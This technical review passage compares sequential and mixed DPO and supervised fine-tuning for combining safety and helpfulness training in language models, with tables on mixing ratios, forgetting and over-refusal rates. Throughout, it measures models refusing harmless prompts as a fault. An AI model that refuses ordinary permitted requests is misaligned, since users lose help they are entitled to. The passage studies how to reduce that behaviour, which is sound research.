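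Both stages in this study used supervised fine-tuning, and the second objective was a downstream task rather than general helpfulness, so the study does not compare two preference objectives. The result is most relevant to a developer who adapts a safety-trained chat model to a narrow use. It is weaker evidence about two DPO stages.

### What could reconcile the findings

Plaut's persistence measure allows a comparison of the DPO studies on one scale. The other studies published all the scores the formula needs, including those of models trained on a single objective. For Bhandari and colleagues, the table uses relative accuracy.

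| Experiment | Safety persistence | Helpfulness persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, plain DPO | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Bhandari and colleagues, HH-RLHF | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Bhandari and colleagues, PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.01 | 0.38 |
| Plaut, ToolEmu | 0.84 | 0.04–0.11 |

Safety persisted better than helpfulness in three of the four experiments. The exception was the only experiment that measured whether a model gives harmful answers to harmful requests.

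Signal strength explains part of the pattern. Harmlessness training produced a margin about 15 times larger on PKU-SafeRLHF than on HH-RLHF, and its effect persisted better there. The strength of the second stage also matters. Helpfulness training raised the win rate of Huang and colleagues' starting model by 27 points and then erased most of the earlier safety training. Plaut's helpfulness training had no effect on average helpfulness and erased little of the earlier safety training.

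A strong first stage is not enough to make its effect last, however. Huang and colleagues also took their safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF, and their first stage raised the harmless rate to 90%, but only about a third of the effect persisted. For the second stage, they used UltraFeedback, where the preferred response is usually the fuller answer, whereas Bhandari and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF's own helpfulness labels, which also favour harmless responses.

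That difference in response style could explain why refusals are so easy to lose. A refusal depends heavily on its first few words. If a second stage teaches a model to begin every reply with a direct and detailed answer, the habit can carry over to harmful requests even if the new data contains none. In ToolEmu, the safe response is often a question or a check before acting, which helpfulness training is less likely to remove. Ung and colleagues also examined whether response format influences forgetting. MORA's results fit the same explanation. Its prompts train a model to refuse one request and answer another in the same reply, and the model kept almost all of its refusals after UltraFeedback training.

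The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, so a high rate in the second stage should increase forgetting. Forgetting also depends on the sharpness of the first stage's minimum, which is how quickly the loss on the first task rises as the weights move away. Ung and colleagues studied both factors in supervised tuning. The learning rate is a less convincing explanation for the differences between the DPO studies. Huang and colleagues used 0.0001, twice the rate in the other two studies, but LoRA also multiplies the adapter's output by a constant, which was 1 in their runs, 2 in Plaut's main runs and 4 in Bhandari and colleagues'. The larger constants roughly offset the lower learning rate in Plaut's runs and more than offset it in Bhandari and colleagues'.

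The choice of reference policy could matter more, because if the original reference is kept, the last objective dominates on shared pairs in the ideal case. Huang and colleagues do not say which reference they used in their plain DPO runs, but the other two studies reset it.

The evaluations also measure different things. Bhandari and colleagues score fixed responses, which does not reliably predict what a model writes. Huang and colleagues count harmful answers directly. Their measure is more sensitive because a small change in the model's opening words can turn a refusal into compliance. Plaut scores the risks of an agent's actions on mostly legitimate requests, so a high score does not show that the agent would refuse a harmful request.

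None of these comparisons settles the argument about over-refusal. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a later helpfulness stage raised the safety-trained model's win rate from 36% to 72%, but the win rate was measured on ordinary requests. Testing the argument's premise would require comparing models trained in both orders on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

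## How the mixing ratio changes the result of mixed training

In mixed training, a developer has to decide how much of each dataset to include. This choice has been studied less than the order of stages in sequential training, and most of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. In those experiments, a small share of refusals in the training data was often enough to change a model's behaviour, and the result also depended on the number of examples, the length of training and the kind of harmless prompts included.

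### What the ratio controls

The ratio sets how often each dataset contributes to the gradient. If a share $w$ of the pool comes from $\mathcal{D}_1$, the average training step follows

$$w\,G_1 + (1-w)\,G_2$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the average gradients per pair in the two datasets. With a share of 10% and batches of 32 pairs, a batch contains about three pairs from $\mathcal{D}_1$, and only 3% of batches contain none. With batches of 8 pairs, 43% contain none. The long-run average is the same, but the signal from $\mathcal{D}_1$ arrives less evenly.

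Equal counts need not give equal influence, because DPO weights each pair by $\sigma$ of its negative margin, and this weight shrinks as the model learns the pair. Suppose half the pool is easy to learn and half is hard, and that after some training the typical margins are 3 and 0.5:

| | Easy dataset | Hard dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool | 50% | 50% |
| Typical margin | 3 | 0.5 |
| Weight per pair | 0.047 | 0.378 |
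| Share of the total weight | 11% | 89% |

The easy dataset would have to make up 89% of the pool to match the hard one at this point. This is a rough estimate, since the responses' length and similarity to each other also affect the size of the gradient.

Bhandari and colleagues' scores on PKU-SafeRLHF suggest that the imbalance can be large in practice. In a single pass, every pair is new to the model, so held-out pairs give a fair estimate of the weights late in a run. After helpfulness training, about 33% of held-out helpfulness pairs had a negative margin. Each of these has a weight above 0.5, so the average weight was at least 0.16. After harmlessness training, only about 4% of harmlessness pairs had a negative margin and the average margin was 14, so the average weight was probably around 0.05 or less. In a pool with equal numbers of both, helpfulness pairs would therefore account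 for most of the later updates.

The shrinking weights also reduce the effect of changing the ratio. A model learns an objective more slowly when that objective has a small share of the pool, so the objective's pairs keep larger weights. Suppose the typical margin reaches 2 when an objective has half the pool, but only 0.5 when it has a tenth. The objective's contribution, which is its share multiplied by the weight, is 0.060 in the first case and 0.038 in the second. Cutting the share by 80% therefore cuts the contribution by only 37%.

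However, a large weight is not always useful. If annotators labelled similar pairs inconsistently, no model can get all of them right. The mislabelled pairs keep large weights, and their gradients oppose those of the other pairs, so a noisy dataset can contribute much of the gradient without improving the model much.

### Ratio, count and loss weight

Developers can give a dataset more influence in several ways, which have different side effects. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 safety pairs and 9,000 helpfulness pairs, and the developer wants to make each safety pair count more or to add more safety pairs. The table assumes one pass with batches of 32.

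| Change | Safety pairs | Helpfulness pairs | Safety's share of the loss | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% | 313 |
| Add 1,000 new safety pairs | 2,000 | 9,000 | 18% | 344 |
| Show each safety pair twice | 1,000 | 9,000 | 18% | 344 |
| Double the loss on safety pairs | 1,000 | 9,000 | 18% | 313 |
| Remove half the helpfulness pairs | 1,000 | 4,500 | 18% | 172 |

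Of the ways to change the mixing ratio, only adding new pairs provides more information. Repeating existing pairs makes memorisation more likely. Doubling the loss on those pairs has a similar average effect to repeating them, but adds no training steps. Removing helpfulness pairs nearly halves the training run, so helpfulness gets fewer updates as well as a smaller share of the mix.

An experiment on mixing ratios has to choose what to hold constant, because adding safety data either reduces the amount of helpfulness data, if the total is fixed, or lengthens the run, if the amount of helpfulness data is fixed. In the ideal case, where training reaches the optimum, the ratio affects the final policy only on prompts that both datasets share. A run of a few hundred steps usually stops well before that point, so the ratio can matter for every prompt.

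### Three ways to set the mixture

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of setting the mixture for DPO. They drew on ten preference datasets for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, including UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, and trained all the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 for one pass over the data.

The simplest method was to fix the ratio. Yang and colleagues tried ratios of honesty and harmlessness data to helpfulness data of 1/5, 1/10 and 1/20, so the honesty and harmlessness data made up about 17%, 9% and 5% of the mix. A ratio of 1/10 usually worked best. They reported scores only for the best ratio, so it is unclear how much the choice mattered.

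They also refined the pool with ArmoRM, a reward model that scores responses on several attributes. Following the procedure from SimPO, they had a model write several responses to each prompt, then used the highest-scoring one as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response. This can change what a model learns from the pool even if each dataset's share stays the same.

The remaining method filters the data to limit conflict between objectives. It uses a measure of this conflict introduced by Hummer, a project on preference datasets whose objectives compete less with one another. Yang and colleagues refined the pool using feedback from an AI model such as GPT-4 and kept the measure below 20%. This method gave the best overall result on both models, and the fixed ratio gave the worst. However, the pools differed in content as well as proportions, so the comparison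 doesn't isolate the effect of the ratio.

The starting model may help explain why a small share of honesty and harmlessness data worked best. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already gave safe responses to 91% of prompts on one safety benchmark but scored 27% on OR-Bench, an over-refusal test on which higher scores are better, so it had more room to improve on over-refusal than on safety. Training on helpfulness data alone raised its OR-Bench score to 42%. A model that starts out unsafe could need a different mixture.

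A developer with ten datasets cannot test every combination. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *LLM-jp-4* when they chose data for a training phase before supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Including or leaving out each of their eight candidate datasets gave 256 possible combinations, so they used a fractional factorial design to estimate each dataset's effect from only 16 runs. Some effects changed after supervised fine-tuning. One science dataset's effect on a benchmark fell from large and positive (1.90 on a standard scale of effect size) to slightly negative (−0.15). A mixture that looks best at one stage may therefore not be best for the finished model.

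### Ratio sweeps in supervised fine-tuning

Three studies from 2026 varied the mixture more systematically. All of them used supervised fine-tuning, not DPO.

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) combined safe responses to harmful requests with helpful responses to harmless requests that sound dangerous, which they call over-refusal data. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five models that can handle Arabic on a mix of refusals and ordinary helpful answers. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) varied the share of general instruction data in the safety training of a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian-Portuguese model.

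| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 1,000–1,400 safety and 600–1,400 over-refusal examples | Starting model, training settings, test prompts | Total number of examples, from 1,600 to 2,800 |
| Zbib and colleagues | Refusals, from 30% to 5% of the data | Test prompts, random seed, one pass over the data | Training budget, which they did not fully equalise |
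| Menezes and colleagues | General data, from 10% to 60% | 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful examples, starting model, training settings | Total number of examples, from about 2,000 to 4,500 |

The Arabic study shows that a small share of refusals in the training mix can have a large effect. Each cell in the next table gives the percentage of harmless prompts the model refused, then the percentage of harmful prompts it refused.

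| Model | Before training | 30% refusals | 5% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19 / 86 | 28 / 95 | 18 / 92 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11 / 80 | 36 / 95 | 26 / 93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10 / 71 | 35 / 96 | 23 / 92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 / 70 | 31 / 96 | 19 / 92 |
| Fanar 9B | 29 / 75 | 15 / 88 (at 25%) | 9 / 79 |

In the first four models, the refusal rate on harmless prompts was 10 to 13 points lower when refusals made up 5% of the training mix than when they made up 30%, while the rate on harmful prompts was only 2 to 4 points lower. Fanar's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell further, and it seems to need a larger share of refusals. When trained on refusals alone, every model refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within 30 steps.

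An automatic judge labelled these responses and matched the final human labels on about 89% of an audited sample. The figures for harmful prompts do not directly measure safety, because a response that does not refuse can still be harmless.

Li and colleagues found a similarly uneven effect in a separate comparison with a fixed total of 2,400 examples, which isolates the ratio better than their main sweep:

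| Training data | Unsafe responses to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Over-refusal only | 27.4% | 18.1% |

The equal mix did much better on both measures than it would have if the effects were proportional to the shares. In that case, it would have fallen halfway between the extremes, at 14.7% and 37.3%.

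In the Manacá sweep, raising the share of general data from 10% to 40% cut over-refusal from 11 to 3 of 34 harmless prompts, while refusals of harmful prompts fell from 16 to 15 of 16. Menezes and colleagues identify 40–50% as the best range, partly because over-refusal rose again at 60%. But that rise was from two prompts to four, with one training run per setting. They treat the exact range as exploratory, and the sample is too small for a firmer conclusion.

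### How counts and training length blur the ratio

Li and colleagues tested equal mixes with 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 examples of each kind. The models gave 31, 22 and 21 unsafe responses, respectively, to 2,000 harmful prompts and refused 11, 7 and 8 of 500 harmless ones. The results varied somewhat even though the ratio stayed the same, but chance could explain much of the difference. The refusal rates on harmless prompts are also misleadingly low because those prompts came from the same generation process as the training examples. On outside benchmarks, a model trained on their final equal mix refused 27.7% of harmless prompts.

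Training length can matter more than the ratio. With refusals fixed at 30% of the data, ALLaM refused 40% of harmless prompts after 50 steps but only 19% after 200. That drop is larger than the difference between its runs with 30% and 5% refusals. Over the same steps, Qwen2.5 7B's refusal rate rose from 26% to 40%. Zbib and colleagues therefore do not claim that the ratio caused the differences they observed.

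A dataset's share of the mix can also shrink because its size stays fixed while other data is added. While developing Manacá, Menezes and colleagues increased the harmful prompts from 50 to 465 but kept general data at 200 examples. The general data's share fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, with the model refusing half the harmless test prompts. Raising general data to 1,700 examples reduced over-refusal to 23.5%. Developers who keep adding safety data to an existing pool without adding general data could have the same problem.

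### Why the kind of benign example matters

Harmless prompts that sound dangerous give a model more practice in telling safe requests from harmful ones than ordinary prompts do. Li and colleagues argue that safety training should focus on these boundary cases and on harmful requests disguised as harmless ones, because the model has to judge what the user is really asking for.

Their results support this. In one experiment, they kept the total at 2,400 examples but changed the rule for selecting them. Both rules selected prompts that activate safety-related features inside a language model. The original rule identified these features by comparing how often they were active on safety data and general data, while the alternative used another model to identify them from their descriptions. Safety was almost the same with either rule, but the alternative increased refusals of harmless prompts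 from 27.7% to 39.1% in a Llama model and from 15.9% to 18.8% in a Qwen model.

The last revision of Manacá had a similar result. Menezes and colleagues noticed that the model wrongly refused questions such as how to help a friend in crisis. They increased the helpful examples from 145 to 280, with extra copies of good answers about crises, and kept general data at about 48% of the mix. The model then wrongly refused 4 of 34 test prompts, down from 8. The added examples made up only a few per cent of the data, though the test was small.

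The effect of DPO also depends on the rejected response. For a harmless prompt, a pair directly discourages refusing if the rejected response is a refusal, but not if both responses are helpful answers, when the model only learns which answer is better. Zbib and colleagues compared the two kinds of pair in DPO runs that followed supervised fine-tuning. Every run used a pool of 10,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful prompts. As before, each cell gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused, then the percentage of harmful prompts refused.

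| Model | Before DPO | Helpful answer over helpful answer | Helpful answer over refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 16.5 / 92.3 | 17.3 / 88.0 | 16.3 / 88.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0 / 92.8 | 28.3 / 94.5 | 31.3 / 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.8 / 85.7 | 17.9 / 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.6 / 92.4 | 14.7 / 90.3 | 13.8 / 89.4 |

The expected advantage did not appear. The kind of pair changed the refusal rate on harmless prompts by at most 3 points, and Llama refused more of them when refusals were the rejected responses. This may be because the prompts came from a general collection. A model can quickly learn to prefer answering an ordinary prompt over refusing it, and the weights of those pairs then shrink before the model learns anything from them about borderline requests. Testing this would require the same comparison on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

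The table also shows that the same ratio can affect models differently: an equal mix made Llama refuse more of everything and both Qwen models refuse less of everything. In another Llama run with pairs of helpful answers, the model refused 74.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 28–29% in two similar runs. The runs differed in the order of the data file, but the training software reshuffled the data, so the cause is unknown. Since similar runs can differ this much, developers should repeat a run before attributing its result to the ratio.

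### Applying the supervised results to DPO

The share of general data that works best in a supervised sweep may not be the best for DPO. In supervised training, every general example directly raises the probability of an answer, so adding general data counteracts a habit of refusing. A DPO pair with two helpful answers has no such direct effect, so a 40% share of these pairs may affect the model quite differently from a 40% share of general data in supervised training.

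DPO can also change its training metrics without changing what the model writes. In one of three unsuccessful attempts, Menezes and colleagues trained an earlier Manacá model to prefer refusals to its own harmful answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit reward of the refusals rose by 0.85, making them about 5,000 times more likely. The margin reached 1.03 and training accuracy was close to 100%, yet the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests, evidently because its initial tendency to comply was too strong. In such a case, a different mixing ratio might change the margins but not the answers, so a ratio sweep for DPO needs to test generated responses.

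### Published recipes for pooled DPO

The equal mix from the Arabic study is one of the few recipes documented with exact proportions. Half of its 20,000 pairs ranked a refusal above a harmful response, using prompts translated from BeaverTails, an English safety dataset. The other half used harmless prompts with either kind of benign pair. Zbib and colleagues trained all the model's weights for one pass, about 625 steps, with $\beta = 0.1$, a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and batches of 32. They did not test other ratios with DPO, so there is no evidence that an equal mix is best.

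The *Index SLM Technical Report* describes a larger pool of over 100,000 pairs for a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. The pairs covered writing, instruction-following and safety. A reward model scored sampled responses for the writing pairs, people constructed and labelled the instruction-following pairs, and the chat model wrote its own refusals for the safety pairs. Training took one pass with $\beta = 0.1$ and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The report does not give each area's share of the pairs, so other developers cannot reproduce the mixture.

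## Direct comparisons of mixed and sequential training

Three research teams trained models with both schedules and published final scores for each. Lou and colleagues used an altered version of PKU-SafeRLHF, Yang and colleagues used a collection of ten preference datasets, and Li and colleagues used the six tasks of the LifeAlign benchmark. Their results disagree, and in each experiment something besides the schedule changed or may have affected the result.

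| | Altered PKU-SafeRLHF | Ten datasets | LifeAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Same | Same | Same |
| Training data | Same responses, different labels | Different selections of datasets | Same six datasets |
| Passes over the data | Two per sequential stage, not stated for the mixed run | One | Three |
| Training method | DPO | DPO | Supervised fine-tuning and DPO |
| Repeated runs of either schedule | None reported | None reported | None reported |

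### Two objectives on altered PKU-SafeRLHF

Lou and colleagues used plain sequential DPO and mixed DPO as baselines for their method. They started from Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on general instructions. Every DPO run used LoRA adapters, $\beta = 0.1$ and the same learning rate, on about 26,900 preference pairs.

Lou, Zhang and colleagues altered the data to make the objectives conflict more, as described in an appendix to their preprint *SPO* (2024). Wherever one response was harmless and the other harmful, they replaced the harmless one with a one-sentence refusal. The harmlessness label still favoured the refusal, but the helpfulness label now always favoured the harmful answer. The change affected about 5,100 pairs, or 19% of the total.

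The sequential run trained on the helpfulness labels and then on the harmlessness labels. The mixed run, DPO-Mix, merged the two labels of each pair into one:

| Responses in the pair | Helpfulness label | Harmlessness label | DPO-Mix label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal and a harmful answer | Harmful answer wins | Refusal wins | Refusal wins |
| Two harmless answers | More helpful one wins | More harmless one wins | Random |
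| Two harmful answers | More helpful one wins | Less harmful one wins | Rule not stated |

The harmlessness label probably determines the last row too. If so, DPO-Mix uses no helpfulness labels and amounts to harmlessness training with random labels on some pairs. In a shuffled pool, by contrast, each of the 5,100 altered pairs would appear twice with opposite labels, which cancel out.

GPT-4 compared each baseline's responses with those of Lou and colleagues' method. The published figures are the method's win rates. The table instead shows each baseline's win rate, so higher is better. This is 100 minus the published figure, since ties count as half a win.

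| Model | Test questions | Mixed (%) | Sequential (%) | Helpfulness only (%) | Harmlessness only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 12.7 | 18.5 | 52.1 | 35.4 |
| 7B | AlpacaEval, helpfulness | 22.1 | 22.0 | 52.3 | 31.4 |
| 7B | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 42.3 | 58.1 | 36.7 | 51.9 |
| 7B | PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness | 44.6 | 59.5 | 34.2 | 53.7 |
| 13B | HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 40.1 | 18.5 | 52.8 | 36.0 |
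| 13B | AlpacaEval, helpfulness | 41.0 | 18.5 | 55.9 | 33.7 |
| 13B | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 41.4 | 42.5 | 23.9 | 48.2 |
| 13B | PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness | 40.0 | 45.7 | 22.4 | 49.0 |

At 7B, sequential training was about 15 points ahead on harmlessness, ahead on one helpfulness test and level on the other. At 13B, mixed training was about 22 points ahead on both helpfulness tests, while sequential training had a small lead on harmlessness that could be due to chance. On average across the four tests, sequential training led by about 9 points at 7B and trailed by about 9 points at 13B.

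Much of this reversal comes from DPO-Mix's win rate on the HH-RLHF helpfulness questions, which rose from 12.7% at 7B to 40.1% at 13B, while the other three baselines in the table changed by less than a point. With one run at each size, we can't tell whether the larger model learned more from the merged labels or one of the two runs was unusual.

At 7B, DPO-Mix did worse on all four tests than the model trained only on harmlessness, as one would expect if the random labels in DPO-Mix only added noise. At 13B, however, DPO-Mix was more helpful than the harmlessness-only model, which noise alone doesn't explain.

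The sequential models also scored 9 to 18 points lower on helpfulness than the models trained only on harmlessness. Forgetting can't fully account for this, because a model that had forgotten everything from the first stage should have matched the harmlessness-only model. Lou and colleagues think the 13B model overfitted to harmlessness, because it always gave extremely simple, harmless responses. The amount of training may have contributed, since the sequential models made four passes over the responses in total. If DPO-Mix made only two, it also had half as many updates as the sequential run.

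The evaluation also has limits. For the harmlessness questions, GPT-4's score is the average of its ratings for safety, understanding of the user's intent, and quality of language, so a model that refuses everything could have the best safety rating and still lose. In a check on 1,450 response pairs, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 99.5% of the time on safety but only 63.7% of the time on helpfulness, where the two schedules differed most at 13B.

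Lou and colleagues also ran sequential DPO on the unaltered dataset, training on harmlessness first, but reported no mixed run on it. Their comparison of sequential and mixed training therefore covers only the data they had made more contradictory.

### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Yang and colleagues mainly study model merging, but they also run DPO on mixed data and in three sequential stages. Their mixtures used a fixed ratio, selection by a reward model, or a filter that limits conflict between objectives. The three-stage run was part of a separate experiment on adding new preference data over time.

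The two experiments used different data. Yang and colleagues sorted their ten datasets into five groups, according to what the annotations measured. The mixtures drew on all five groups, but the three-stage run used only three:

1. Helpfulness and honesty (UltraFeedback).
2. Helpfulness and harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF and Nectar, a dataset of ranked chatbot answers).
3. Helpfulness alone.

It left out the datasets labelled only for honesty or only for harmlessness. A difference in the final scores could therefore come from the data as easily as from the schedule.

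In the table, "helpfulness" is the average score on eight benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. "Honesty" is the share of responses without hallucinations on HaluEval-Wild, and "safety" is the share of safe responses on Salad-Bench. OR-Bench measures over-refusal, and a higher score means the model refuses fewer harmless prompts.

| Training | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safety | OR-Bench | Overall gain (%) |
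|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B-Instruct** | 58.79 | 53.50 | 91.16 | 26.97 | – |
| Mixed, fixed ratio | 59.68 | 54.67 | 92.06 | 35.36 | 3.85 |
| Mixed, reward model | 60.24 | 55.50 | 92.11 | 42.12 | 7.68 |
| Mixed, conflict filter | 60.35 | 55.60 | 92.10 | 50.11 | 10.16 |
| Three stages | 58.72 | 53.20 | 90.63 | 71.61 | 12.21 |
| **Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2** | 41.70 | 62.17 | 78.07 | 74.68 | – |
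| Mixed, fixed ratio | 41.67 | 62.00 | 81.13 | 72.97 | 0.18 |
| Mixed, reward model | 42.30 | 61.95 | 81.10 | 75.55 | 1.21 |
| Mixed, conflict filter | 42.50 | 62.05 | 81.85 | 75.28 | 1.53 |
| Three stages | 42.29 | 57.40 | 80.77 | 83.16 | 0.35 |

The overall gain is the average percentage change in three scores, one each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where the harmlessness score is the average of safety and OR-Bench. For the three-stage Llama run, it is

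$$\frac{-0.12 - 0.56 + 37.30}{3} = 12.21\%$$

Helpfulness, honesty and safety all fell slightly. The whole gain came from OR-Bench, which rose by almost 45 points. The Llama model started with a very low OR-Bench score, so even a moderate improvement there has a large effect on the percentage.

Leaving out OR-Bench reverses the ranking on Llama. With Salad-Bench as the only harmlessness score, the three mixtures gain 1.6% to 2.4%, while the three-stage run loses 0.6%. On Mistral, the mixtures gain 1.2% to 2.2% and the three-stage run loses 0.9%. A fair comparison should include OR-Bench because over-refusal is a fault, but the ranking on Llama depends on how much weight that benchmark gets.

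Some of the published averages for Llama also don't match the individual benchmark scores. Recalculating them lowers the gain from 7.68% to 6.4% for the mixture selected by a reward model, and from 10.16% to 8.8% for the mixture with the conflict filter. The gain from three-stage training barely changes, at 12.1%.

The scores after each stage show where the changes happened:

| Model and benchmark | Start | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
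|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, OR-Bench | 26.97 | 39.80 | 77.95 | 71.61 |
| Llama, honesty | 53.50 | 56.00 | 52.20 | 53.20 |
| Mistral, OR-Bench | 74.68 | 77.23 | 78.54 | 83.16 |
| Mistral, honesty | 62.17 | 61.33 | 56.40 | 57.40 |

The second stage caused the largest rise in Llama's OR-Bench score and the largest fall in honesty in both models. Its data had similar effects when Yang and colleagues trained on it alone. Llama's OR-Bench score rose to 58.86, and its overall gain was 9.68%, close to that of the best mixture. Mistral's honesty fell to 50.60, lower than in the three-stage run. Much of the difference between the schedules may therefore come from how much of this data each run contained.

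The effects of the separate datasets were not additive, however. Training Llama on the third group alone raised its OR-Bench score from 26.97 to 42.06, but training on the same data in the third stage lowered it from 77.95 to 71.61. This data may move a model towards a particular refusal rate, so its effect depends on the rate before training. Yang and colleagues suggest that forgetting between stages can improve the balance between objectives. That could be true of refusals, since forgetting how to refuse helps on OR-Bench, but Llama's honesty gain from the first stage disappeared in the second.

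The helpfulness average is also a weak measure of the quality of ordinary conversation. MT-Bench is the only one of the eight benchmarks that grades open-ended answers. Yang and colleagues averaged its score, which is on a scale from 1 to 10, directly with seven percentages, so a gain of a full point on MT-Bench raises the average by only 0.125.

### Six tasks in LifeAlign

LifeAlign provides the strongest result for mixed training. Li and colleagues built the benchmark to test how well a model retains earlier preferences over a long series of tasks. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on six datasets in this order:

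1. Capybara-Preferences, for following instructions.
2. HC3, a collection of answers by human experts and ChatGPT.
3. The harmlessness half of HH-RLHF.
4. The helpfulness half of HH-RLHF.
5. Safe-RLHF, for safety.
6. TruthfulQA, with questions that invite common misconceptions.

Each task was trained with three passes over the data for supervised fine-tuning, then three for DPO. The joint run trained on all six tasks together, and Li and colleagues treated it as an upper bound for methods that learn one task at a time. They also trained a separate model for each task. The table shows the final scores, averaged over the six tasks. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L measure word overlap with a reference answer, and the judge was a DeepSeek model.

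| Measure | Sequential | Joint | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 11.53 | 30.64 | 28.72 |
| ROUGE-L | 15.76 | 26.34 | 27.27 |
| Judge | 39.72 | 57.01 | 54.84 |
| Average | 22.34 | 38.00 | 36.94 |

Joint training scored slightly higher on average than the separate models, so there is no sign that pooling the six tasks hurt overall performance. Sequential training was far behind both. Again, two entries don't match the individual task scores, which give 44.52 for the sequential run's judge score and 29.03 for joint training's BLEU-4. With these corrections, the overall averages are 23.9 for sequential training and 37.5 for joint training, a gap of 13.5 points instead of 15.7.

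The judge's scores show that the losses were uneven:

| Task, in training order | Sequential | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| Capybara-Preferences | 34.74 | 52.88 |
| HC3 | 37.68 | 56.35 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 50.23 | 50.19 |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 34.57 | 54.01 |
| Safe-RLHF | 43.05 | 60.09 |
| TruthfulQA | 66.87 | 68.55 |

The sequential model nearly matched joint training on TruthfulQA, as expected for its most recent task. It also matched joint training on HH-RLHF harmlessness, the third task, but was 19 points behind on HH-RLHF helpfulness, the fourth. Time since training therefore can't explain the whole pattern.

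Answer length may explain part of this difference. TruthfulQA's reference answers are usually a single sentence, so a model that has just learned to imitate them may answer everything briefly. That would hurt most where users want detail, and less where a short refusal is acceptable. The HC3 results on BLEU-4, a word-overlap metric that penalises answers much shorter than the reference, fit this explanation. Sequential training scored 0.50 and joint training scored 22.33. The published results don't include the lengths of the generated answers, which would settle the question.

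If this explanation is right, supervised fine-tuning probably did more damage than DPO, because it trains the model directly on the reference answers and used a learning rate 20 times higher. A sequence of DPO stages without supervised fine-tuning might lose much less. The benchmark therefore supports joint training for a pipeline that repeats both phases for every task, but it doesn't measure how much of the advantage of joint training would remain with DPO alone.

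Li and colleagues tried other task orders with their own method and two of the alternatives, but reported plain sequential training only in the order above. Putting TruthfulQA first would be a useful check, because the model would then learn a different style of answer in the final stage.

### Designing a matched comparison

A matched comparison would use the same pairs, labels and number of updates for both schedules. For example, with two datasets of 9,000 pairs each and batches of 32 pairs, one pass over both datasets takes about 563 updates, whether they come one after the other or in a shuffled pool. None of the three experiments made such a comparison with DPO alone.

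Equal data and updates would still leave two differences. A sequential run normally resets the reference policy between stages, and it also restarts the learning-rate schedule, so the second stage begins with large updates again. Either could change the result even if the order of the data did not matter. An extra run could separate these effects:

| Run | First half of training | Second half of training | Restart in the middle |
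|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Both datasets | Both datasets | No |
| Mixed with a restart | Both datasets | Both datasets | Yes |
| Sequential | First dataset | Second dataset | Yes |

Comparing the first two runs would show the effect of restarting, and comparing the last two would show the effect of separating the datasets. The sequential run would need to be done with the datasets in both orders.

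A fair test would also give both schedules the same number of tuning trials, including those used to choose a mixing ratio or a stage order. With the same $\beta$, a sequential run that resets its reference can move further from the original model than a mixed run, so researchers should try several values of $\beta$ for each schedule and compare the best trade-offs each can reach. Yang and colleagues tuned their single-group models over four values of $\beta$ and two learning rates.

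Repeated runs matter because similar DPO runs can produce very different results, as the Llama runs in the Arabic study did. If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 4.2 points, so a 5-point advantage would be weak evidence that one schedule is better. With five seeds per schedule, the standard error falls to 1.9 points.

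The models should then write responses to ordinary requests, harmful requests, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Scoring the three separately would avoid the problem in Yang and colleagues' results, where a change in one benchmark decided the overall ranking.

Two recent studies have parts of this design. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares five public DPO datasets under a fixed training procedure, because earlier work had not compared released DPO mixtures under the same conditions. It does not compare training schedules. Bhandari and colleagues report eight two-stage runs, but without a mixed run for comparison or repeated seeds. Training on a shuffled pool of the same pairs would add only four runs per seed, one for each dataset, or eight with the restart control.

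## Constraining the later stage to protect the earlier objective

When preference datasets arrive one at a time, a developer can change the later stage's loss so that it also favours the earlier objective. Sequential Preference Optimization (SPO), which Lou and colleagues compared with their mixed and sequential baselines, does this by adding one term to the DPO loss. COPR stores examples from earlier stages and penalises the model if its behaviour on them drifts.

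### Deriving the SPO loss

The first stage of SPO is ordinary DPO, which turns the starting model $\pi_0$ into $\pi_1$. The second stage maximises the new reward $R_2$ within two limits. The model must stay near $\pi_1$, and its average reward on the first objective must not fall below a threshold:

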